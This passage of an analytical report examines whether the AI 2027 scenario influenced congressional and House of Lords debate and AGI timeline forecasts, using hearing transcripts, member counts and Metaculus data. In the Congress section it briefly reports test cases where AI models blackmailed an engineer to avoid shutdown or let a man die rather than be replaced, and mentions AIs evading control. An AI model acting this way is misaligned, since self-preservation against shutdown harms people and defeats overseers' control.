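The size of the effect is also uncertain. Because each experiment was expensive, the researchers added more only until the result passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about twice the estimate. The study is therefore stronger evidence that publication increases discussion than that the increase is 10%.

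Opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. This could be a composition effect, with people who already agreed becoming more willing to say so. In later experiments with a German news site, *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) found large effects on readers' factual knowledge but approximately none on their political attitudes.

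The study makes it plausible that *AI 2027* increased discussion of AI, since a few small magazines increased discussion of a topic with about three articles. The scenario may have had a larger effect. In an informal look at a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, King and colleagues found that discussion of water quality more than tripled for a day, though they had deliberately looked for stories likely to stand out.

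In the experiment, several outlets ran short pieces for their regular readers in the same week. The news coverage of *AI 2027* resembles that treatment more closely than the scenario itself does, since the scenario was a single long piece on a new website. But the experimental coverage was certain to appear, and a coin flip set its date. Editors and podcasters, by contrast, chose to cover *AI 2027*, partly because their audiences were already interested in AI. Without it, some of them would probably have run another AI story.

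The timing also differed, because the researchers picked weeks they expected to be quiet, whereas *AI 2027* came out the day after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Page views of the experimental articles fell by 96% within six days, but months after its release, the film about *AI 2027* was still getting more views on most days than the channel's newer film. The scenario may therefore have caused many small bursts of attention, each at a time when other AI news could also have caused one.

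Even with randomly assigned publication dates, the researchers needed 35 experiments to distinguish the effect of publication from ordinary variation in what people post. *AI 2027* had only one release date, which its authors chose, and there is no comparable week without the release to measure it against.

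## References to scenarios in legislatures

Legislatures publish transcripts of what their members say, so anyone can search them for a scenario's name, ideas or authors. Some matches are stronger evidence of the scenario's influence than others. A general mention of AGI could have come from almost anywhere. An idea or phrase that also appears in the scenario narrows the possible sources, and a citation by name shows that the speaker, or whoever drafted the speech, had at least heard of it. A politician's own statement that the text changed her view is better evidence still. Inviting an author to testify takes the most effort, since committees have few places for witnesses.

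This ranking is a poor guide to how much a scenario mattered. A minister might rewrite a bill after reading a scenario but never mention it, leaving no reference in the legislative record. A backbencher might also cite a scenario in a question that has no effect on policy.

### Talk of AGI in Congress

Members of Congress were discussing advanced AI well before *AI 2027* came out. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified for a total of 15 hours, and they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. In 2024, House leaders of both parties appointed a 24-member task force, which made 85 recommendations. Representative Seth Magaziner told the news outlet NOTUS that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, had said in 2023 that AI was the most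 important issue Congress would face.

To attribute later talk of AGI to *AI 2027*, a researcher would have to show that such talk increased. The six hearings would make a reasonable baseline. The researcher could compare mentions of AGI per hour in them with those in similar hearings after April 2025, although a rise would also reflect other developments in AI over the same period.

On 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after the scenario's publication, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that lawmakers showed an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". It added that spring 2023 had looked similar and that its optimism might be wishful thinking.

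No member or witness names *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness* in the 100 minutes of discussion transcribed in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). If *AI 2027* had caused the shift in policy attention, one might expect somebody to have mentioned it.

The committee members also drew on other material. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced AGI with a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He also displayed a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, and said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. Neal Dunn, a Republican, was disturbed by a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being turned off. Krishnamoorthi asked about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI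 let a man die rather than be replaced. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a witness at the hearing and could confirm the details.

Krishnamoorthi used a clip from *The Matrix*, a story his audience already knew, to illustrate his worry about AGI. This doesn't show that the film persuaded him to worry. A politician who cites *AI 2027* may also be using a familiar story as an illustration, so treating the citation as proof of influence requires a reason why it differs from the film clip.

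A scenario may have influenced a question even if the transcript doesn't mention it. An aide who read *AI 2027* in April could have drafted a question in June without citing it. Campaigners who lobby congressional offices have said that press coverage helps them mainly because staff are more willing to meet a group they have read about. A scenario could therefore lead to a news story, a meeting, a briefing note and finally a question that doesn't name it. But if influence is inferred whether or not a scenario is cited, no transcript could be evidence against it. A claim of uncredited influence needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as an aide's recollection or an early draft of the question.

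### Borrowed ideas and phrases

*AI 2027* is largely about a company that automates its AI research while China tries to catch up. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closer to this plot than any other member. He said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and asked how the United States could use this ability while keeping China from doing the same. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, answered that the danger starts when an AI can build its own successors.

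But Aschenbrenner had written about automated AI research a year earlier, and Clark told Moran that it was a "fundamental opportunity and challenge". The year 2027 is not distinctive either. Clark told the committee three times that he expected extremely powerful AI around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so a member who came away expecting it in 2027 could have got the date from him.

Unusual phrases are easier to trace. Clark described powerful AI as being like "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase popularised by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Beall used it later in the hearing, crediting "my friend Jack". The phrase can therefore be traced to an AI company. Nobody mentioned OpenBrain or anything else invented for the scenario.

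Other phrases are too common to show where a speaker got them. Beall told the committee that AI systems "are not really built. They are grown." In January 2026 Baroness Foster said much the same in Britain's House of Lords. She may have borrowed the idea from Beall, but many people who write about AI make the same point.

A search for "Situational Awareness", the title of Aschenbrenner's essays, has a similar problem. Transformer praised the "situational awareness" of the lawmakers at the June hearing, which may have been an allusion to him. But when Kokotajlo told senators in 2026 that AIs were becoming "situationally aware", he was using a technical term, unrelated to the essays, to say that AIs increasingly understand when someone is testing them.

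### Did *Situational Awareness* lead to the "Manhattan Project" proposal?

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It is a chapter of the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The proposal clearly resembled Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

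On a forum where people in AI safety debate strategy, some readers thought it likely that Aschenbrenner's essays had influenced the commission. Their evidence was that many important people had read the essays and that he had promoted them hard. One distressed reader argued that the AI safety movement shared the blame because it had helped to form his ideas.

The commission did not credit him in the recommendation or in the chapter's introduction, which lists the chapter's sources as a hearing held in February 2024, consultations with experts, and open-source research. The lack of credit is weak evidence against his influence, because "open-source research" could include a widely read set of essays and an expert could have passed on their argument. A citation would have shown that a staff member had used the essays for something, perhaps a figure about computing power, but not that they were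 the reason for the proposal.

The dates are somewhat more informative. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held its hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), four months before the essays came out. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who later defended the AGI proposal in public, gave an opening statement. So the commission was already studying technological competition with China. But the chapter that drew on this hearing also covers batteries, biotechnology and quantum computing, so the hearing doesn't prove that anyone had yet thought of an AGI project. Drafts of the recommendation from before June 2024 would be much better evidence.

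Helberg gave Reuters his reasons on the day the report came out: countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and China was "racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Aschenbrenner would have agreed, but so would many people in Washington who had never heard of him. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission had "threadbare evidence" for calling for such a race. Thin reasoning also makes a proposal harder to trace to an earlier text, because there are fewer arguments to compare.

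The Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for Americans to make about a race to develop a powerful technology. At the June 2025 hearing Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, and Zach Nunn, a Republican, both made it. The commission's detailed requests were more distinctive, and included multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies and a "DX rating", which gives a project priority for supplies under a defence programme. Whoever suggested the DX rating probably influenced the proposal more directly than whoever popularised the analogy. Aschenbrenner's essays may have made the idea of a government AGI project easier to take seriously, but there is no good evidence that the commission would have left the idea out if he had not written them.

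### *AI 2027* and ControlAI in the House of Lords

On 22 January 2026, nine months after *AI 2027* was published, a government-side member of the House of Lords cited it by name in a question recorded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. The member pointed to the speed of AI's advance and the risks described in "analyses such as AI 2027", and asked how the government was preparing. The member also asked whether the House could work better across departments in a year when it had no specialist AI committee.

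The minister replied that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was working on the risks with international partners. Neither the minister nor any later speaker discussed the scenario. Another member asked about a timetable for laws on AGI and superintelligence, citing experts' warnings that these technologies could lead to human extinction. The minister responded by describing the government's existing approach to regulation.

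The question is good evidence that a British legislator could by then cite *AI 2027* without explanation, but weak evidence that the scenario prompted the question. The phrase "analyses such as" suggests that another report would have served just as well. If the speaker had named the AI Security Institute's latest report instead, the question would have been the same and the minister could have given the same answer. The citation seems to have been mostly incidental, although the scenario may still have first interested the speaker in the subject.

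The Lords held two longer debates on similar questions that month, and both opening speakers thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron said he was grateful for its support in preparing his speech (Hansard, 2026). On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked it for "the support it is giving me" as he opened a debate on an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). These acknowledgements are much stronger evidence of influence than the citation of *AI 2027*, because the speakers said that the group had helped them.

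Fairfax built his debate around a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control. Hunt quoted a warning Amodei had published that week, a December report from the AI Security Institute, and a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that he would support a pause if others joined it. Neither man mentioned *AI 2027*, though Fairfax recommended the film *Ex Machina*.

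Other speakers on 8 January used many of the same quotations. Several cited Anthropic executives, and Baroness Cass said that she could drop some of her quotes because the House had already heard them. The speakers may have received the same briefing, or they may have chosen famous remarks. Baroness Browning mentioned a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, so ControlAI was not the only group supplying material.

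On 29 January Lord Strasburger described something very like the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. He spoke of an AI that improves itself too fast for people to intervene, and of a misaligned superintelligence that might use biological weapons. But both ideas are older than *AI 2027*, and he cited a survey of AI researchers and Geoffrey Hinton as his authorities. The scenario might have reached him through a ControlAI campaigner who had read it, which would make ControlAI an intermediate step rather than a rival cause. However, ControlAI could also quote Hinton, Amodei and MI5, and could probably have helped bring about these debates without any scenario.

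### Politicians who say what they read

In May 2025 Vice President Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo only days before, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). thezvi's *AI #117*, an issue of an AI newsletter, cites Vance's remark as a reason to write essays, since someone like the vice president might read them.

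Vance's remark shows that he had encountered the scenario, but not that it changed his mind. It would be more useful if he had explained what he believed beforehand and which part of the text changed his view, because one could then check his account against his earlier speeches. If he had already been saying the same things, the scenario may have reinforced his views or given him a new example, but it was not their source.

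Lord Fairfax's statement in the Lords came closer to this standard, though it was about a different text. He traced his lifelong interest in the dangers of AI to *The Silicon Idol*, a book by an Oxford astrophysicist, and said he had spoken about his concerns in the House in his twenties. That earlier speech should be in the parliamentary record, so a historian could check it for the book's arguments. It would still be hard to know how much an existing interest had led him to read the book.

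Politicians also explain changes of mind without crediting any text. Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic member of the House, has said that he became much more worried about AI over five years. He explained this by comparing the evolution of algorithms to that of living things, many of which survive by deception. Somebody may have suggested the comparison to him, and people often remember an argument after forgetting where they came across it. Politicians' own accounts can therefore miss a scenario's influence as well as exaggerate it.

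### An author before the Senate

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 at a hearing chaired by the Republican senator Josh Hawley. In his five-minute opening statement, Kokotajlo introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He mentioned the AI Futures Project but not *AI 2027*.

He did present the scenario's central idea. He said that once companies automate AI research, people will be like the board of directors of a company composed entirely of AIs, and will rely on explanations written by AIs to understand what is happening. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff end up in much the same position. A search for the title would miss this, but the source of the idea is certain because he co-wrote the scenario.

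The invitation shows that somebody on the subcommittee wanted senators to hear from Kokotajlo, but not that the senators had read his scenario or that he persuaded them. Hawley was already interested in AI before *AI 2027* came out, having been the senior Republican on the subcommittee that held the oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. A chairman who already worries about AI is likely to invite witnesses who share his worries, so the invitation may have resulted from concern in Congress rather than caused it.

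What senators do with the testimony would be better evidence of influence. Kokotajlo called for far more transparency, complaining that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had been given six days on the premises. He also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%. Few people had been asking Congress for a cap of that kind, so if a senator later proposes one, the hearing will be a likely source. Even then, the proposal would be attributable more to the testimony than to *AI 2027*, which makes no policy recommendations.

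### Counting members' positions

Individual cases cannot show whether opinion moved across a whole legislature. Counts of how many members took the subject seriously before and after a scenario came out would be better evidence. Two people have published counts for the US Congress on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI.

The first count appeared in January 2026. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for public statements by every member of Congress and GPT-4o to score them. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. For 151 others, Claude found no substantial quotes about AI. In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously.

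The counts of about 20 and 162 members measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that some 142 members changed their positions in ten months. The main score in January measured how seriously a member took AGI, and about a third of the members on the list were there mainly because they feared losing a race with China. Amram's A and B grades are for taking catastrophic risk seriously, which those members might not do. A senator who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus could also get a good grade from Amram without believing that AGI is near.

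Using AI to score members adds another difficulty. Amram had Claude grade everyone, then checked nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House, which supplies about three-quarters of the total. If 500 members have said nothing to deserve an A or a B, and the model wrongly gives one to 5% of them, this would add 25 members, more than the whole January count. Amram collected members' Twitter posts and other statements. A search that finds more old remarks will also raise the total, making Congress look more concerned even if nobody has said anything new.

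The two counts also cover different Congresses. The January count covered the one then sitting, while Amram counted the one that takes office in January 2027, after the midterm elections. If ten members who never spoke about AI retire and ten newcomers who campaigned on its dangers replace them, this composition effect raises the count by ten, although no member has changed her mind.

Such counts also tend to rise over time because old statements stay on the record. The January list included Dan Crenshaw, a Republican, because of a podcast he recorded in 2023, and Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, largely because of a question she asked at the June 2025 hearing. Unless graders give more weight to recent remarks, a member who has since lost interest will still count as concerned.

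Even a careful human grader can get different results from a small change in method. Anusha Mathur of NOTUS classified 256 members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed, then emailed them to ask whether they agreed. After their offices objected, she moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group. One was Dave Min, who had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if politicians failed to prepare for AI. His office wanted him described differently and sent her a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation".

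Mathur found a clear partisan divide, with nearly 70% of Republicans positive and nearly 60% of Democrats critical. The January count showed no obvious partisan split in how seriously members took AGI. Both findings could be correct, since a member may expect AGI soon and want the United States to build it as fast as possible.

A fair comparison would follow members who served throughout, apply one rubric to what they said in equal periods before and after publication, and hide the dates from the graders. For *AI 2027*, the earlier period would have to end by March 2025. The two LessWrong counts were published nine and nineteen months after the scenario, so even if they were comparable, the difference between them would only measure change during 2026.

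Many events in that time could have alarmed Congress. In September, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that concern about developers losing control of their models had grown after several high-profile cyber incidents, and that lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals. Amram thinks Congress could be persuaded to act in 2027, especially if there are more such warning shots or another media event on the scale of Jacob Coxon's public warning about AI. Amram does not mention scenarios.

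## Movements in forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Legislators rarely say when they expect AGI, but forecasters publish dates and revise them, so their records are an obvious place to check whether *AI 2027* changed timeline beliefs. The most quoted figure comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events and build a track record. During 2025, the year *AI 2027* came out, the forecast date on its main AGI question shifted later by more than two years.

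### How Metaculus arrives at a date

On a Metaculus date question, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates. Metaculus combines everyone's latest forecast, gives recent ones more weight, and displays the median. The nth forecast, counting from the oldest, has a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half the total weight. A few dozen active users can therefore move the displayed date even if everyone else leaves an old forecast in place.

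The site's FAQ gives an unweighted example with three forecasters and a yes-or-no question. Alex puts the chance at 80% and Bailey at 60%, so the community forecast, which is the median, is 70% on the first day. Cedar joins on the second day at 20%, and the median drops to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it drops to 50%. The forecast has fallen by 20 percentage points, although none of the three changed their estimate.

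Metaculus's chart shows the community forecast as it stood on each day, and earlier days are not recalculated when forecasters join or leave. A researcher can therefore check whether the forecast changed soon after the scenario was published on 3 April 2025. A sudden move towards earlier dates that week would be some evidence that the scenario had an effect, provided nothing else important happened in AI at the time. No change would be weaker evidence against an effect, because most of the scenario's audience came later.

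Forecasts also depend on how the question defines AGI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves a copy of the question from 26 February 2026, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, and must be able to assemble a detailed model car when given suitable robotic equipment. A forecaster could accept everything *AI 2027* says about automated programming and still give a late date because she expects robots to lag behind. She might also change her date after robotics news unrelated to the scenario.

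### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

People who write about AI usually quote the Metaculus date only a few times a year. Wiblin gave the dates for the start of 2025 and January 2026 in his review for 80,000 Hours. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives the July 2025 date to the nearest year, and the copy at Longterm Wiki adds one for February 2026. The latest date comes from the question's own page on Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A Metaculus list of AI questions also showed a date some months earlier.

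| Date of reading | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| Between May and October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 |

*AI 2027* was published between the first two readings, which are half a year apart, so they cannot show how the forecast moved in April. They do suggest that at least 18 of the 28 months of lengthening had happened by July. That does not fit well with Wiblin's account, in which enthusiasm for short timelines lasted through early 2025 and faded in the second half of the year. Metaculus users may have lost their enthusiasm earlier than the people he talks to, or may never have fully shared it.

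The forecast date for AGI moved later by more than two years in 2025, after *AI 2027* came out, then earlier by three and a half years in 2026. If the scenario caused whatever changed after its publication, it made AGI seem further away in 2025. This is possible, since a vivid story can provoke rebuttals that some readers may find more convincing. But few people who discuss the scenario's influence have this effect in mind, and anyone who rejects the before-and-after comparison for 2025 cannot rely on it for 2026.

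Any estimate of the scenario's effect on the Metaculus date depends on what the date would have been without the scenario, which nobody observed. Someone who believes the scenario shortened timelines can assume November 2034 and conclude that it made the date a year earlier. A sceptic can assume November 2033 and find no effect, and someone who believes in a backlash can assume November 2032 and conclude that the scenario lengthened timelines by a year.

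Earlier movements were so large that they don't help much in choosing between these dates. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the date on the same question had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, well before *AI 2027* was published. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast in AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks moved from 2059 to 2047. With swings this large, a scenario could shift a forecast by six months and no one would be able to see it in the totals.

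### How the median can move when nobody changes their mind

Suppose five people forecast AGI in 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036 and 2040. Their median is 2033. If two newcomers join and forecast 2027 and 2028, the median moves to 2031. This two-year shift is a composition effect, since none of the original five changed their forecast.

A change in who is forecasting can hide a real change in forecasts. If five forecasters expect AGI in 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036 and 2040, their median is 2033. If each then brings their date forward by a year, and two sceptics join with forecasts of 2045 and 2050, the median moves back to 2035, even though all five original forecasters now expect AGI sooner.

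A published scenario could easily produce a composition effect. People who already expect AGI soon might hear about *AI 2027*, discover Metaculus through the discussion of it, and enter their dates. The scenario would then have moved the median earlier by attracting attention, without changing anyone's timeline beliefs. Metaculus also lets users reaffirm a forecast by entering the same number again to show that they still hold it. A reaffirmed forecast should gain weight because it is recent. If news about AI brings optimists back to the site more often than sceptics, the median could move even with no newcomers.

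Between February and December 2026, the number of people who had forecast on the main question rose from about 1,800 to about 1,900. Under Metaculus's weighting, a hundred newcomers would be enough to shift the date substantially if most of them arrived late in the period. Many existing users probably also changed their minds. The two effects can't be separated using the public chart, but Metaculus could recalculate the median using only people who forecast both before and after a given day. Doing this for 3 April 2025 would be one of the easiest useful tests of the scenario's influence.

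### Following the same people

In April 2026 a forecaster tried to get around the problem by charting the predictions of individual people. The chart included only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty, using similar definitions of AGI. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025 Dario Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with an excellent record, moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

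Changes in who was forecasting can't explain this pattern, so at least some of the movement on Metaculus probably reflects people changing their minds. The chart is too coarse to isolate any effect of *AI 2027*. The chart's maker acknowledged using loose definitions, counting an AI that can do any coding task as roughly equivalent to one that can automate nearly all remote work. He also rounded the forecasts to four dates, one of which was "early 2025", so forecasts from February and May 2025 would share a label even though only the May forecast could show an effect of the scenario. People who publish repeated forecasts are also an unusual group, and many of them know one another.

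The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a larger group of people for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. When experts disagree this much, replacing some of them can easily change the median, so it is important to compare forecasts from the same people over time.

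The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) gave in the panel's first wave with those they gave in April and May 2026. They estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

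This is good evidence that experts came to expect somewhat more from AI, but it has two serious limitations as evidence about the effect of *AI 2027*. First, the initial wave ran from June to August 2025, at least two months after the scenario appeared, so the panel has no earlier answers for comparison and would not show a change in anyone the scenario persuaded in April. Second, the repeated question is about impact, and a person can raise their estimate because they think AGI will matter more, without expecting it any sooner.

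The panel's question about AGI was new in 2026. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition required AI to beat highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and required most of the panel to agree that this had happened. The Metaculus forecast was 2033 in February and 2030 later in the year. The gap of almost two decades between these two respectable groups is far larger than any change within either during 2025 or 2026, so a politician's idea of what forecasters think may depend mostly on which group's forecasts an adviser presents.

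Murphy and colleagues also found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of warnings from the heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence. *AI 2027* had been out for months by then and evidently hadn't persuaded most of these experts, though it might have shifted their forecasts somewhat toward its own. Participants wrote 1.7 million words of explanation, and searching these for mentions of the scenario would at least show how many had it in mind.

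### How the scenario's own authors changed their forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts are also useful because the two already knew everything in the scenario when it came out, so reading it can't explain how their forecasts changed afterwards. If their dates moved in step with those on Metaculus, they and the Metaculus forecasters were most likely responding to the same news about AI.

In 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved later by similar amounts. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the original timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, tracks their median dates for a "superhuman coder" in its *AI 2027 Update*. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2029 during the year, and Lifland's moved from 2030 to about 2032. Kokotajlo attributed his change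 to better models of AI progress and to progress that was slightly slower than he had expected.

Some of the lengthening came from correcting a mistake rather than from news. Wiblin noted that the team's first model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements in AI, and that including it pushed their dates back by one or two years. Metaculus users might have reacted to the same correction, or to other people's criticisms of the model. In this way, a short-timeline scenario could lengthen timelines by stating its assumptions clearly enough for people to find the weak ones.

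The forecasts reversed direction in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By then the team was forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their main evidence was METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. The team had thought this length doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now thought it doubled every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to complete from three years to one.

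A simple extrapolation shows how much such changes move the forecast date. In April 2026 the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. If a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching three-year tasks takes 12 doublings, which is five and a half years at the old rate and four years at the new one. Reaching one-year tasks takes 10.4 doublings, or about three and a half years at the new rate. The faster doubling saves 18 months, and lowering the requirement from three years to one saves about another six. Kokotajlo's model allows growth to speed up, so its dates are earlier.

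In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, although they had added two new ways of estimating them, from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. They had previously been vague about whether their forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown, but from then on they assumed that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for government intervention would get an earlier date from this change alone.

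The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At this more advanced milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group said the biggest single reason for the change was a new report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by then.

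The team's forecast had returned to 2027, the year in the scenario's title, but because of a measurement published nineteen months after the scenario. Someone who first heard about a 2027 intelligence explosion from *AI 2027*, dismissed the idea, and then in November 2026 came to expect one might well say that the scenario had been right, but it would be misleading to say that it had convinced her.

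### The scenario as a yardstick

A scenario can also affect forecasts less obviously, by giving people something to compare events with. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They later revised this to about 75%. They treat the comparison as an additional method of forecasting. If events move at three-quarters of the scenario's speed, reaching a milestone should take a third longer than it does in the scenario.

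FutureSearch's forecaster used the scenario less formally. In 2025 he found it far-fetched and expected superhuman coders in 2032. A year later he was struck by how much of it resembled the news. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over the company's safety commitments, and Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking skill had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. He moved his forecast for superhuman coders to 2031 and said the parallels made later parts of the scenario seem more likely.

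This is the clearest case of *AI 2027* contributing to a change in a forecaster's timeline belief. The text alone hadn't persuaded him, and the same events might have moved him less without a story to fit them into. But the change was only one year, and he had worked with the people who wrote the scenario, so he knew it much better than most people do. Judging a long scenario by its correct predictions can also mislead, because it makes so many that some will resemble the news. He acknowledged that he couldn't measure how many details were right or how close they came.

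### How far to trust forecasters' reasons

Forecasters' explanations can suggest causes that a chart cannot show. Wiblin thought timelines lengthened in 2025 because reasoning models improved much more at mathematics and coding than at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of their gains also seemed to come from running them for longer on each problem, and it would be expensive to keep increasing that time. In February 2026 he said that AI experts were shortening their timelines again, after new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and a surge of interest in Claude Code, a coding agent.

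If Wiblin is right, the effect of *AI 2027* on beliefs was probably short-lived, or at least too weak to withstand a few months of disappointing news. But he admitted he wasn't very confident in his explanation, and he was describing the mood of a whole industry from the outside.

Forecasters, like politicians, can misreport their reasons. A forecaster might credit METR's measurements because they sound more rigorous, when she was really influenced by imagining the events in a scenario. She may also not know what influenced her. In a comment on the forum version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one experienced forecaster compared his medians with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after looking at his numbers more carefully. He wrote that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". If he can be unsure of his current forecast, he may be even less sure what changed it.

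A forecaster's explanation can also be hard to connect to their number. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at why the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had written that the test was quite hard, but it wasn't clear how this led them to a particular score. Similarly, someone who writes that "*AI 2027* made me take short timelines seriously" could have changed their forecast by six months or ten years.

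The AI Futures Project's explanations are easier to check, because anyone can put the old values back into its public model and see how much each change moves the date. This shows that the stated changes are enough to produce the new forecast, but not that the team chose the new values for the reasons it gave. In August, its members acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing.

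### Forecasters who read one another

Metaculus hides the community forecast when a question first opens so that the earliest predictions don't influence later ones too much. The main AGI question has been open for years, so new forecasters can see the community's predicted date before choosing their own. If they start from that date and adjust it a little, their forecasts contain less independent information than they appear to.

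Suppose Ana expects AGI in 2032, and Ben and Chloe both expect it in 2034. Ana reads a new report and changes her forecast to 2028. Ben and Chloe haven't read it, but they respect Ana, so each moves halfway to her new date, to 2031. The median falls from 2034 to 2031. Only Ana has looked at the evidence, but an observer who sees all three forecasts move earlier may think the evidence is strong.

AGI forecasters influence one another, and some say so. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to the views of some AI company researchers it respects, who expected automated research sooner than it did. In August Kokotajlo used a slower rate of improvement than his own calculation suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. This is often sensible, since other people may know something you don't. But it means that when many named forecasters pushed their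 forecasts back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, they were not providing independent evidence of what caused the shifts.

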